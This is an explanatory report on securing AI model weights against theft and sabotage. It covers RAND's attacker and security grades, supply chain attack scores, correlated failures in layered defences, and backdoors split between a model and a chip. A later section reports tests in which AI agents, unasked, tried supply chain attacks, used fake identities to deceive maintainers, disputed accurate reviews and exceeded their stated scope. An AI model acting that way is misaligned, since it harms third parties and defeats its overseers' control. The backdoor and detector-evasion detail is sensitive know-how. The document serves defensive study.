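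The report cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After *t* months, the fraction of the original compute still needed is:

2^(−t/8)

After a year that comes to about 0.35. A rival with a year's worth of such improvements could match Tarn's training run with roughly 35,000 accelerators instead of 100,000. The 0.35 figure is an average for the whole field, so stealing one method would usually save less. The rival would also need data, engineers and the 35,000 accelerators, whereas someone who steals weights can use the model almost immediately. But a good method can improve every model the rival trains afterwards.

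Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining insights, in nine categories. Most come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include coaxing information out of employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and risks from former staff. The report also sets out five insight security levels, each building on the one before and meant to withstand the attacker grade of the same number:

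- Level 1 adds a few basic measures to those for weights, such as intrusion detection.
- Level 2 restricts sensitive research to the teams that need it and adds exit procedures for departing staff.
- Level 3 divides research into formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people, and adds checks for insider threats.
- Level 4 uses encryption to separate compartments, along with shielded rooms and strict travel policies.
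- Level 5 bars people from working across the most sensitive compartments, bans remote work on insights and includes living quarters on site.

These levels rest on expert judgement, mainly from a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 participants. They broadly agreed on the first two levels but argued over whether the benefits of the stricter measures would justify the burden on research.

RAND had considered five environments for weights, from training to a customer's own site. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analysed insights, they dropped that approach and organised their analysis around the insights' characteristics and the possible attacks. Asset tracing is limited here because Tarn can't list every conversation about how it trained its weights, the way it can list every machine that holds them.

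Sherman argues more broadly that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time: training data around 2017, and weights now. His framework has seven components: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, APIs (the interfaces through which programs use a model) and software development kits. His warning applies more to people who treat RAND's 2024 report as a complete threat model than to the report itself, which explicitly leaves out other assets. Sherman's list is also partial because it covers data and deliberately excludes compute, so a team relying on it would still need to add chips.

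### Why a map for theft can miss sabotage

Tarn's table lists places where someone could read the weights, but a saboteur may never need to read them. To use the backdoor described earlier, an attacker must contribute to the training data and later make a limited change to the model's inputs. The table covers neither step. RAND leaves data poisoning out of its 38 attack vectors because it is unlikely to be part of a theft.

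Defences against theft may not protect against sabotage. Sherman notes that encryption and access controls do not adequately address poisoned training data. The size of the weights offers little protection, because a saboteur doesn't have to move 2 terabytes anywhere. Following the advice to keep fewer copies can make sabotage harder to detect, since Tarn may need an independent, older copy to check whether someone has altered the current one.

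Sabotage can start far from the weights, as in one attack that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe. Developers often use software libraries to vary their training examples, for instance by altering images slightly. An attacker who compromised such a library could insert a trigger just before each example reached the model. Inspecting the original data later would not reveal the trigger. Developers rarely save the altered examples, because they would have to store a new copy of the dataset for every pass through it. Tarn could reduce the risk by using only a version of the library that it had checked, and by keeping random samples of what the training job received.

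To find threats like this, Tarn would have to trace the weights backwards as well as forwards, recording who could write to the data, code and settings that produced them. The asset-centric method allows for this, because it covers writing to assets as well as reading them, and follows dependencies between them. It is less helpful with the foundry, which never holds a copy of the weights. Chips are not among the eight asset types, so an altered circuit would enter Tarn's threat model only if a hardware specialist thought of it and worked out what it could do to the weights.

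## Starting from the attacker

Tarn's asset map omits the foundry, and how much that matters depends on who wants the weights. A disgruntled researcher can't alter a circuit in a Taiwanese factory, but an intelligence service might be able to. Some security specialists therefore start with the attacker. They consider the claim "the weights are secure" incomplete until Tarn specifies which attackers the weights are secure against.

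RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* applies this approach to AI by placing attackers on a common scale. General security frameworks have instead moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, which works well enough when an organisation mainly risks its own money. RAND is concerned that two AI developers could both promise strong security but mean very different things by it, even though the public might also suffer if either developer's weights were stolen. Several developers had already published voluntary policies that tie security to how dangerous a model is, often by naming the attackers their security should withstand, but RAND found in 2024 that these policies lacked concrete plans. RAND also acknowledges that a fixed list of requirements can distract an organisation from its own needs.

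### Five grades of attack and five of defence

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
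| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Lone professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | Crime syndicates; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
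| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The grades describe operations, so the same intelligence service can run operations at more than one grade. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. Tarn therefore has to consider both whether a state wants its weights and how badly.

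The budgets leave out a lot. At OC4, $10 million is $100,000 per person for the year, which would barely cover salaries in some countries. The figure makes sense only if the state has already paid for most of the tools.

Each grade of attack has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 operations, one at SL2 can likely thwart most OC2 operations, and so on up to SL5, which should withstand OC5. RAND's benchmark for each level is a sample system with the minimum measures it considers necessary, including those of the levels below. SL1 has ordinary precautions such as multifactor login, and SL2 keeps weights off staff devices. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing when it is available. RAND offers these benchmarks as a starting point, not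 a compliance standard.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously. The rest were six government national security staff, six specialists from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

RAND then compiled its 38 attack vectors from the literature and the interviews. It sorted them into nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the main defences, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. A vector could join the list in any of three ways:

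- RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.
- Several experts said that real cases existed but were not public.

Experts next estimated how feasible each vector was at each grade, saw the draft scores, and argued about them at in-person workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND calls the final figure a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or remarks that could not be averaged. RAND ignored opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not carry out an attack they had already carried out several times.

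A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for one operation by the most capable attackers in the grade against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them takes other attacks. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to try.

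These definitions limit what Tarn can do with the numbers. It can't multiply several scores together to get the odds of a complete theft, because each score already takes account of whether the attacker could carry out the steps that come before. It also has to remember that a low score applies to a single attempt. If *n* independent operations each have a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

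1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack with a 10% chance of success scores only 1, but if ten groups try it independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are rarely so independent. For example, ten groups using the same flaw in the same package will probably all succeed or all fail.

### The supply chain scores

RAND lists three vectors under supply chain attacks. A fourth, deliberate compromise of the machine learning supply chain, is in its AI-specific category.

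| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure built into its codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

According to these scores, ten experienced criminals with $1 million would succeed more often than not with three of the four supply chain vectors, although people often associate such attacks with governments. At OC4, only nine of the 38 vectors score 5, and three of those nine are supply chain vectors. Stealing information held by a vendor is harder at every grade from OC2 up, perhaps because the attacker has to find a vendor that has something useful.

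The assumption about defences probably fits Tarn's suppliers better than Tarn itself. A developer with 100,000 accelerators should be well past SL1, but the firm that repairs its servers may well take only the precautions of an average company.

The headings are very broad. "Services and equipment" seems to include both a payroll provider with a weak password and an accelerator with a hardware Trojan. An OC3 group could plausibly get into the payroll provider, but a 60–80% chance of the same group getting a working Trojan through a foundry is much harder to believe. RAND scores a vector by what the most capable attackers could do with it, so the 4 presumably reflects the easier targets. Tarn would need to split this row before using it to decide how much to spend on checking chips.

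### From a score to a control

RAND uses the scores to decide at which level a defence should start. Measures against a vector belong in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. For code built into Tarn's codebase, that works as follows:

1. The scores from OC1 to OC5 are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5.
2. OC2 is the first grade above 1.
3. Measures against this vector should therefore start at SL2, and SL3 to SL5 inherit them.

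RAND's SL2 benchmark includes a review of vendors' and suppliers' security. SL3 adds an inventory of software and requires suppliers to be about as secure as the organisation itself. Under SL3, any program with access to the weights should also use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established and highly trusted. RAND's overview tables group the measures by subject, so matching them to this vector is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

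The rule does not explain everything in the benchmarks. At SL1, a developer is already expected to check that software is reputable before using it, even though the vector scores only 1 at OC1. RAND says it adjusted the benchmarks on experts' advice, partly so that a system would still have some protection if one measure failed.

A vendor review would not have stopped the fake PyTorch component, because nobody chose its author as a supplier. An inventory would have helped Tarn find the affected machines afterwards. The restriction on outside code would have helped most, because a program that can read the weights would have used very few packages that an attacker could imitate.

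The SL3 requirement for equally secure suppliers is much harder to meet. RAND wants the whole supply chain monitored and secured, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". Tarn can put that in its contract with the cooling company, but it has no contract with the volunteers who write its thousands of free packages, so the most it can realistically do is reduce the number that run near the weights. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that when an attacker is persistent, "the attack surface is the vulnerability." Tarn should therefore assume that a patient attacker will find a flaw somewhere in whatever it exposes.

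The threshold may also be too high for weight theft, because a company cannot take stolen weights back. Under the rule, a vector with a 15% chance of success needs no dedicated measure at that level, which seems reasonable for an attack that a company could recover from.

### What a state adds

Criminals already score well on the supply chain rows, so moving from OC3 to OC4 adds only one point on each. The gap between criminals and states is much larger on other vectors.

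| Vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to many zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker has not yet found or fixed. An OC3 group has a good chance of finding one (that vector scores 4), but a state may have a stockpile. If Tarn finds and fixes one flaw, a state with a stockpile can use another the next day, while a criminal group may have to search for a new one.

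States can also spend years on an attack, as they do in OC5 operations. RAND says most of the groups known as advanced persistent threats, which include state hackers, remain undiscovered for years. This patience matters especially for chips, because few criminal groups would pay to tamper with a design that might bring them nothing for that long.

Human agents are another advantage, though only some kinds are limited to states. Bribery and extortion score 4 at both OC3 and OC4, so a criminal group with money can manage them about as well as a typical state operation. Getting an agent hired takes much longer, and its score rises from 1 at OC3 to 5 at OC5. Tarn's suppliers hire staff too, and an agent might find it easier to get a job with the repair company than with Tarn.

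Physical access follows a similar pattern. Criminals have a fair chance of getting to a device outside the main site, but a state is far more likely than they are to get past a data centre's guards and locks. RAND also includes military takeover, which scores 1 for every category below OC5 and only 2 for OC5.

In RAND's table, nine attack vectors score 1 for attackers up to OC3 and higher for states, although the text gives the number as eight. The nine include side channels and breaking physical hardware security, but none of the four supply chain vectors. A state's special advantage seems to be what it can do once it has people or equipment close to the target, and it can use a supplier to get them there.

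The last advantage is cost. Defenders often estimate security by what an attack would cost from scratch. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. If the attacker can use a tool against *n* targets, the average cost per target is:

cost of the tool ÷ n + cost of each use

Suppose each use costs another $5,000. The average across 50 targets is then $15,000, but a state that has already paid for the tool spends only $5,000 to attack Tarn, so the tool's $500,000 price does not protect Tarn. However, each use also gives someone a chance to discover the flaw and get it fixed, so a state may save its best tools for the targets it values most. That is another reason for Tarn to consider where it ranks on a state's list of targets.

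In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to copy the weights secretly. It warns that protection will be much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil. The same presumably applies to suppliers, since such a government may be able to order a factory to cooperate instead of hacking it.

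### Where the experts disagreed

The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. They disagreed much more about supply chain attacks, physical access, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, especially side channels and stockpiles of zero-days. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

Both kinds of disagreement apply to a state attacking through a supplier. The 5s in the right-hand columns of the supply chain table are probably among its least settled numbers, although they look like the most certain. For AI-specific attacks, which include compromising the machine learning supply chain, most experts agreed that nobody really knew.

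Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. If they are right, estimates based on published cases will be too low, and the people who know about the other attacks can't share their evidence. RAND thinks it prudent to assume that its scores may understate the threat. That is sensible, but it also makes the top of the scale hard to test, because a lack of known cases wouldn't count as evidence that an attack is rare.

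### Problems with a single scale

RAND's scale combines money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into one number, and each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below. RAND admits that this is a simplification. The problem is clearest in OC3, which contains both a ten-person hacking team and one unhappy employee. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and its SL3 benchmark combines the measures needed for both.

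Supply chains make attackers even harder to grade. A technician at the packaging factory who can copy the chips' secret keys may have no budget and no hacking skills. He isn't one of Tarn's insiders, so he doesn't quite fit RAND's description of OC3, and his budget alone would put him at OC1. A small country with a weak intelligence service might have legal power over the only factory that makes a certain part. Its officials could enter the factory even though its hackers would be easy to keep out. RAND tells readers to choose the grade that fits best and adjust for the differences, but assessing these two attackers would mostly consist of making those adjustments.

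The scores are also judgements, and no one has checked them against a record of how often such attacks succeed. That would be hard, since failed attacks mostly go unreported and successful ones may stay secret. The scores are still more useful than calling supply chain risk "high", because Tarn's staff can explain why they think a particular number is wrong.

### When AI does the attacking

RAND asked its experts about feasibility before AI systems became much better at hacking. If an amateur working alone can now get help that used to require a professional team, the feasibility scores for the lower grades of attacker need to be updated.

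Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an accident during testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it.

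AISI then looked for the same behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model's only instruction was to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated everything around it, so none of its actions reached a real system. AISI also switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

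Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

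The 29.2% and RAND's 20–40% band measure different things. RAND estimated how often an attacker who wants the weights would succeed against a real company, while AISI counted how often a model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, in a simulation where another model played the victims. A simulated maintainer may be easier to fool than the real one who refused the code. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because the model may have noticed signs that the environment was not real and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

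A later test gives better evidence about ability, though it did not involve suppliers. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), the models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be as low as about 78% (the lower limit at 95% confidence).

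Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In RAND's grading, an OC1 attacker has several days and $1,000, so a median run of either model would fit both limits.

That doesn't make every amateur a serious threat to Tarn. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, whereas RAND's OC1 attacker begins with no access. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security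 team.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Even so, some of RAND's lower scores look out of date, such as the 1 it gave amateurs for finding and exploiting a zero-day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reports that the model built a complete attack on a browser, the sort of tool that RAND priced at $500,000 in its example.

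How much this helps weak attackers depends on whether they can get such a model without its safeguards. They could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that the finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

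AI also helps with some attacks much more than others. A model can look for flaws, write code and impersonate a developer online, but it can't give an amateur a badge to the packaging factory or legal power over a freight company. An amateur with a powerful model might be as good as a state at attacking Tarn's software packages but no better than before at tampering with its chips. Tarn can't describe such an attacker with a single OC number. RAND marked compromise of the machine learning supply chain as something that could change very quickly, but did not give ordinary code built into the codebase the same mark. Given AISI's results, Tarn should probably reconsider the score for ordinary code first.

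## Do the layers fail independently?

A layered threat model gives Tarn at least one control for each layer. Tarn can expect the controls together to be much stronger than any one of them only if an attack that gets past one control is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. Security guidance seldom checks whether this is true. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

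### Two sums

An attacker can get into Tarn's supply chain if just one supplier fails. But defence in depth puts several controls in the attacker's path, so the attacker succeeds only if all of them fail.

Both sums are easy to work through with invented numbers. Suppose six suppliers can each reach Tarn's weights, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting into each of them this year. If those chances are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is:

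1 − (1 − 0.05)^6 ≈ 26%

No single supplier looks alarming, but Tarn has roughly a one in four chance of a compromise somewhere among them.

Now suppose Tarn has three controls that each miss 10% of attacks. If they miss independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Independent layers are attractive because they rarely all fail at once. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion.

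The multiplication stops working when the controls share a reason to fail. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) sets out the correction for two barriers, and the version for three is:

joint misses = c + (1 − c) × q³

Here *c* is the share of attacks in which a single cause defeats all three controls, and *q* is the chance that each control independently misses one of the remaining attacks. If half of each control's misses come from the shared cause, *c* is 5% and *q* is about 5.3%. The joint miss rate is then about 5%, fifty times what it would be if the controls failed independently, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

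Adding a fourth control with the same weakness would lower the rate from 5.01% to 5.00%. Removing the shared cause and keeping three controls would lower it to about 0.015%. *Defense in Depth* (2019) also concludes, in general terms, that extra defences become a worse substitute for better ones as failures become more dependent. Even if the shared cause accounted for only 1% of each control's misses, the joint rate would be double what it would be if the controls failed independently.

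Shared causes affect the supplier calculation differently. If one break-in always compromised all six suppliers, the chance of any compromise would fall from 26% to 5%, but a successful attacker would have six routes to the weights at once.

### Where shared causes come from

Nuclear engineers have to plan for backups that fail together. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recounts that the Fukushima Daiichi plant had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, but one tsunami disabled several of these sources together.

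Software layers can also fail together, though less visibly. Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard cases. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls such correlation a robust result, replicated in experiments sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs generated by 23 AI models and also found substantial shared failure. Tarn should therefore be wary of counting a second AI reviewer as a second independent check on its code.

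*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often filters that check AI agents' actions miss the same harmful ones. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and both missed 5.2% of them, though multiplying their rates predicts 1.1%. A judge paired with a list of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the prediction. These filters are very different from chip factories, but the two language-model judges happened to overlap about as much as Tarn's invented controls do, so the assumption that half of all misses have a shared cause may be less pessimistic than it looks.

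An intelligent attacker makes matters worse because, unlike a tsunami, they can choose where to strike. A 10% miss rate is an average over many attacks. Someone who knows what Tarn checks can look for the attacks that every control misses and use only those. Against that attacker, the joint miss rate could be close to 100%, whatever the average is.

### An attack split between the model and the chip

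Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, built an attack of this kind. An ordinary backdoor sits entirely in the model, which both recognises the trigger and gives the wrong answer. HAMLOCK splits these jobs between the model and the chip. The attacker alters one to three of the model's neurons (units that each calculate a number from their inputs) to produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. A hidden circuit in the chip detects those values, and another then changes the final result to the attacker's chosen answer.

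The attacker needs the model's weights, a few ordinary inputs and a position in the chip's design or manufacture. In one scenario, the victim downloads an already altered model and sends it to a malicious hardware maker. In the other, the victim trains a clean model, and the hardware maker alters both the model and the chip. A layered table would list the model and chip alterations as separate threats with separate controls, although a single supplier could carry out both.

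Amgain and colleagues tested three standard image classifiers (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. The trigger was a square of nine pixels. Without the altered chip, the altered models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of images with the trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. With the altered chip, the attack succeeded every time when it relied on one neuron, and 93% to 100% of the time when it relied on three.

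They then compared HAMLOCK with DFBA, a recent backdoor of the ordinary kind.

| Check | What it looks for | HAMLOCK | DFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer | Never detected | Never detected |
| MNTD | Statistical oddities in the weights | Never detected | Never detected |
| IBD-PSC and TED | Inputs that contain a trigger, using access to the model's internals | No better than guessing | Caught 81% to 100% of triggered inputs |
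| STRIP and BBCaL | Inputs that contain a trigger, using only inputs and outputs | Little better than guessing, even on the altered chip | Little better than guessing in most tests |

The best evidence that splitting the attack helps the attacker is in the third row, where checks that reliably caught the ordinary backdoor failed against HAMLOCK. The altered model, running by itself, still gives the right answer when the trigger is present, so an image with the trigger looks like any other. The other checks failed against both attacks, so their results are little evidence of an advantage from splitting. HAMLOCK still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time after several kinds of retraining and pruning.

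The hardware evidence is weaker. Amgain and colleagues produced circuit designs for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but did not build a chip. The hidden circuits took up at most 0.1% more area. They increased power use by at most 0.05% in two of the designs, but by up to 3.4% in the third, which was very compact. Amgain and colleagues argue that hardware tests would miss changes this small, but they did not run any. How well buyers can detect Trojans is a separate problem.

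HAMLOCK also concerns small custom chips for devices such as sensors and vehicles. The paper explicitly excludes GPUs, so it does not show that anyone could do this to Tarn's accelerators. An attacker would have to plant the circuits before Tarn's model existed, alter the model later, and get the right calculations to run on the right parts of the right chips. Amgain and colleagues think controlling where the calculations run would be manageable on a general-purpose accelerator if the attacker controlled the vendor's software and hardware. That may be realistic for a company that sells both, or for a state that has broken into such a company.

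The narrower lesson for Tarn is that the model and the chip can each pass a separate check and still be unsafe when run together. If Tarn could be sure that nobody had altered its weights between training and loading, it could rule out the signal that activates the chip's circuits. Tarn could also run a sample of real requests on two independently made chips and compare the answers. This would work only if the sample included a request with the trigger, so it is better at detecting frequent sabotage than a single, carefully timed attack. Amgain and colleagues suggest that future design tools could check a model against the layout of the chip it will run on.

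### Small attacks that add up

Attackers can also get by with less access if they combine attacks on different layers. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on compound AI systems, which join several models to databases and other software. They showed that although many published attacks assume the attacker already knows or controls something important, an attack on another layer can often provide that knowledge or control.

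Copying a model through its answers, for example, is easier for a thief who knows its architecture. Patterns in hardware activity can reveal that architecture, and the thief can then copy the model with an ordinary customer's access. In another example, a malicious software package signals when each stage of a calculation starts, which makes it much easier to learn about the model from timing. Tarn might rate either leak as minor if it looked only at the hardware layer.

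Separate scores can therefore be misleading. Banerjee and colleagues noted that a few random errors in a model with billions of weights might be harmless, but the same number could be very damaging if another attack had first identified the critical weights. They called for a common way to score attacks across algorithms, software and hardware, because existing scores for software flaws had no good equivalent for hardware or AI-specific attacks.

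Their evidence varies in strength. Some examples combine techniques that other researchers had already demonstrated separately, while the new attacks on compound systems are only described. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) later presented a tool that assembles such combinations from an attacker's goal and access, but its overall success rates come from multiplying the rates of separate steps, not from measuring whole attacks.

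Long attacks are also harder for the attacker because every step has to work. Four independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 41% of the time. Chu correctly warns that no single-layer defence can observe a whole attack that crosses layers, but a control can stop one essential step without observing the whole attack. Tarn's difficulty is working out which steps are essential.

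### Keeping the layers and linking them

Defenders can still keep their list of layers and add the connections it leaves out. They can do this with an attack graph, in which each point is something an attacker might gain and each arrow is a step from one gain to the next. Tarn can then look for points that appear on many routes to the weights.

Suppose Tarn relies on signed firmware, encrypted memory, and a chip's proof of its own identity. The layered table would list three controls, but a graph might show that all three depend on keys held by one chip company, in which case Tarn has found its *c*. Tarn could then ask for a control that does not depend on that company, such as a limit on outgoing data enforced by another firm's network equipment.

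Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats from research papers and two databases of attacks and incidents, and added data on 854 machine learning code repositories. They used a system based on a language model to extract attackers' techniques, vulnerabilities and the stages of a model's life that these affect, then linked them in a large graph. Some libraries and model hubs had dense clusters of vulnerabilities and lacked effective ways to track problems and pass on fixes.

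The dependencies behind the most severe vulnerabilities included TensorFlow, a machine learning framework, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A layered list can hide shared dependencies. For example, Tarn's storage, management tools and customer interface could all use OpenSSL, so one flaw in it might weaken controls in several layers.

The map has limits. Popular libraries may have more known flaws partly because more people examine them. A graph built from published attacks also can't include a Trojan that nobody has found, and drawing one for Tarn's whole system would require details that its suppliers may not want to share. Graphs are probably most useful for a few important assets, starting with the weights. Tarn would still need the layers because, as Chu points out, a rational attacker will choose whichever layer has no control of its own.

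### A second supplier

Defenders also propose buying critical parts from different companies. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, describe an old dispute in which critics often argued that identical backups were useless against a systematic attack and that diversity was of doubtful value. Littlewood and Strigini found that some basic insights from reliability engineering did apply to security, including the importance of how independent the defences are.

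Whether a second chip supplier helps Tarn depends on which threat it wants to guard against. In this illustration, each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of failing or letting an attacker in.

| Tarn's worry | What has to go wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All its chips become unavailable | Both suppliers fail | 0.25% |
| Altered chips give false answers, and Tarn compares answers from both suppliers | An attacker alters both so that they agree | At most 0.25% |
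| Altered chips give false answers, and Tarn does not compare | An attacker alters either | 9.75% |
| Someone copies the weights | An attacker gets in through either, if each supplier's chips hold a full copy | 9.75% |

Supplier diversity protects very well against shortages and can help against sabotage, but it makes theft more likely because it gives the attacker another place to look. A developer that cares mainly about theft might be safer with one very well-defended supplier than with two ordinary ones. "Use several vendors" is therefore poor advice unless it is tied to a particular threat.

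The table also assumes that Tarn has a real choice of suppliers. TSMC makes so many of the leading AI chips that Tarn could buy from two designers and still get chips made by the same foundry. If an attacker inside that foundry could alter both, the second designer would not give Tarn the independence it had paid for. The same could happen if both designers used the same design software, licensed circuit block, or firmware supplier.

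Concentration can improve security in some ways. If one company did the work of all six suppliers in the first sum and still had a 5% chance of being the way in, the chance of a compromise would be 5% instead of 26%. A large company can also afford better security staff than a small one. But a compromise there could reach several layers at once. It would also let an attacker spread the cost of a tool across many victims, as in RAND's browser example, so the dominant company is likely to face better attackers and its chance of compromise may rise above 5%.

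Where one company dominates a layer, Tarn can't make that layer independent by buying from different suppliers, so it has to find independence elsewhere. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protection channels that rely on different physical signals, technologies and power sources. For Tarn, that could mean monitoring network traffic with equipment that shares no keys, administrators or management software with the accelerators. A Trojan might still read the weights, but getting 2 terabytes out would be harder. When everyone depends on the same foundry, the defenders' reply works much better for theft than for sabotage, because a chip that gives false answers doesn't need to send anything unusual.

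### When a layered model is enough

Tarn can reasonably treat its layers as independent under these conditions:

- The attack does its harm within a single layer, where that layer's control can detect it.
- No supplier, administrator, key or piece of software can defeat the controls in two layers.
- The attacker is not choosing methods specifically to get past Tarn's combination of controls.

A fake Python package aimed at thousands of developers will often meet all three conditions. So will a departing employee with access to one storage system, or a counterfeit part sold only for profit. Layers deal with most of what a security team sees in an ordinary year. A large vendor that supplies chips, firmware and software, or an intelligence service that has studied Tarn for years, is much less likely to meet the conditions. In those cases the layers are still a useful list of places to look,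 but Tarn should not multiply their miss rates.

Testers could measure how far real controls depart from independence. Most tests measure only how often each control misses, not how often several controls miss the same attack. To find that out, testers would need to run the same attacks against every control, letting each attack continue after a control catches it, and record which controls missed which attacks.

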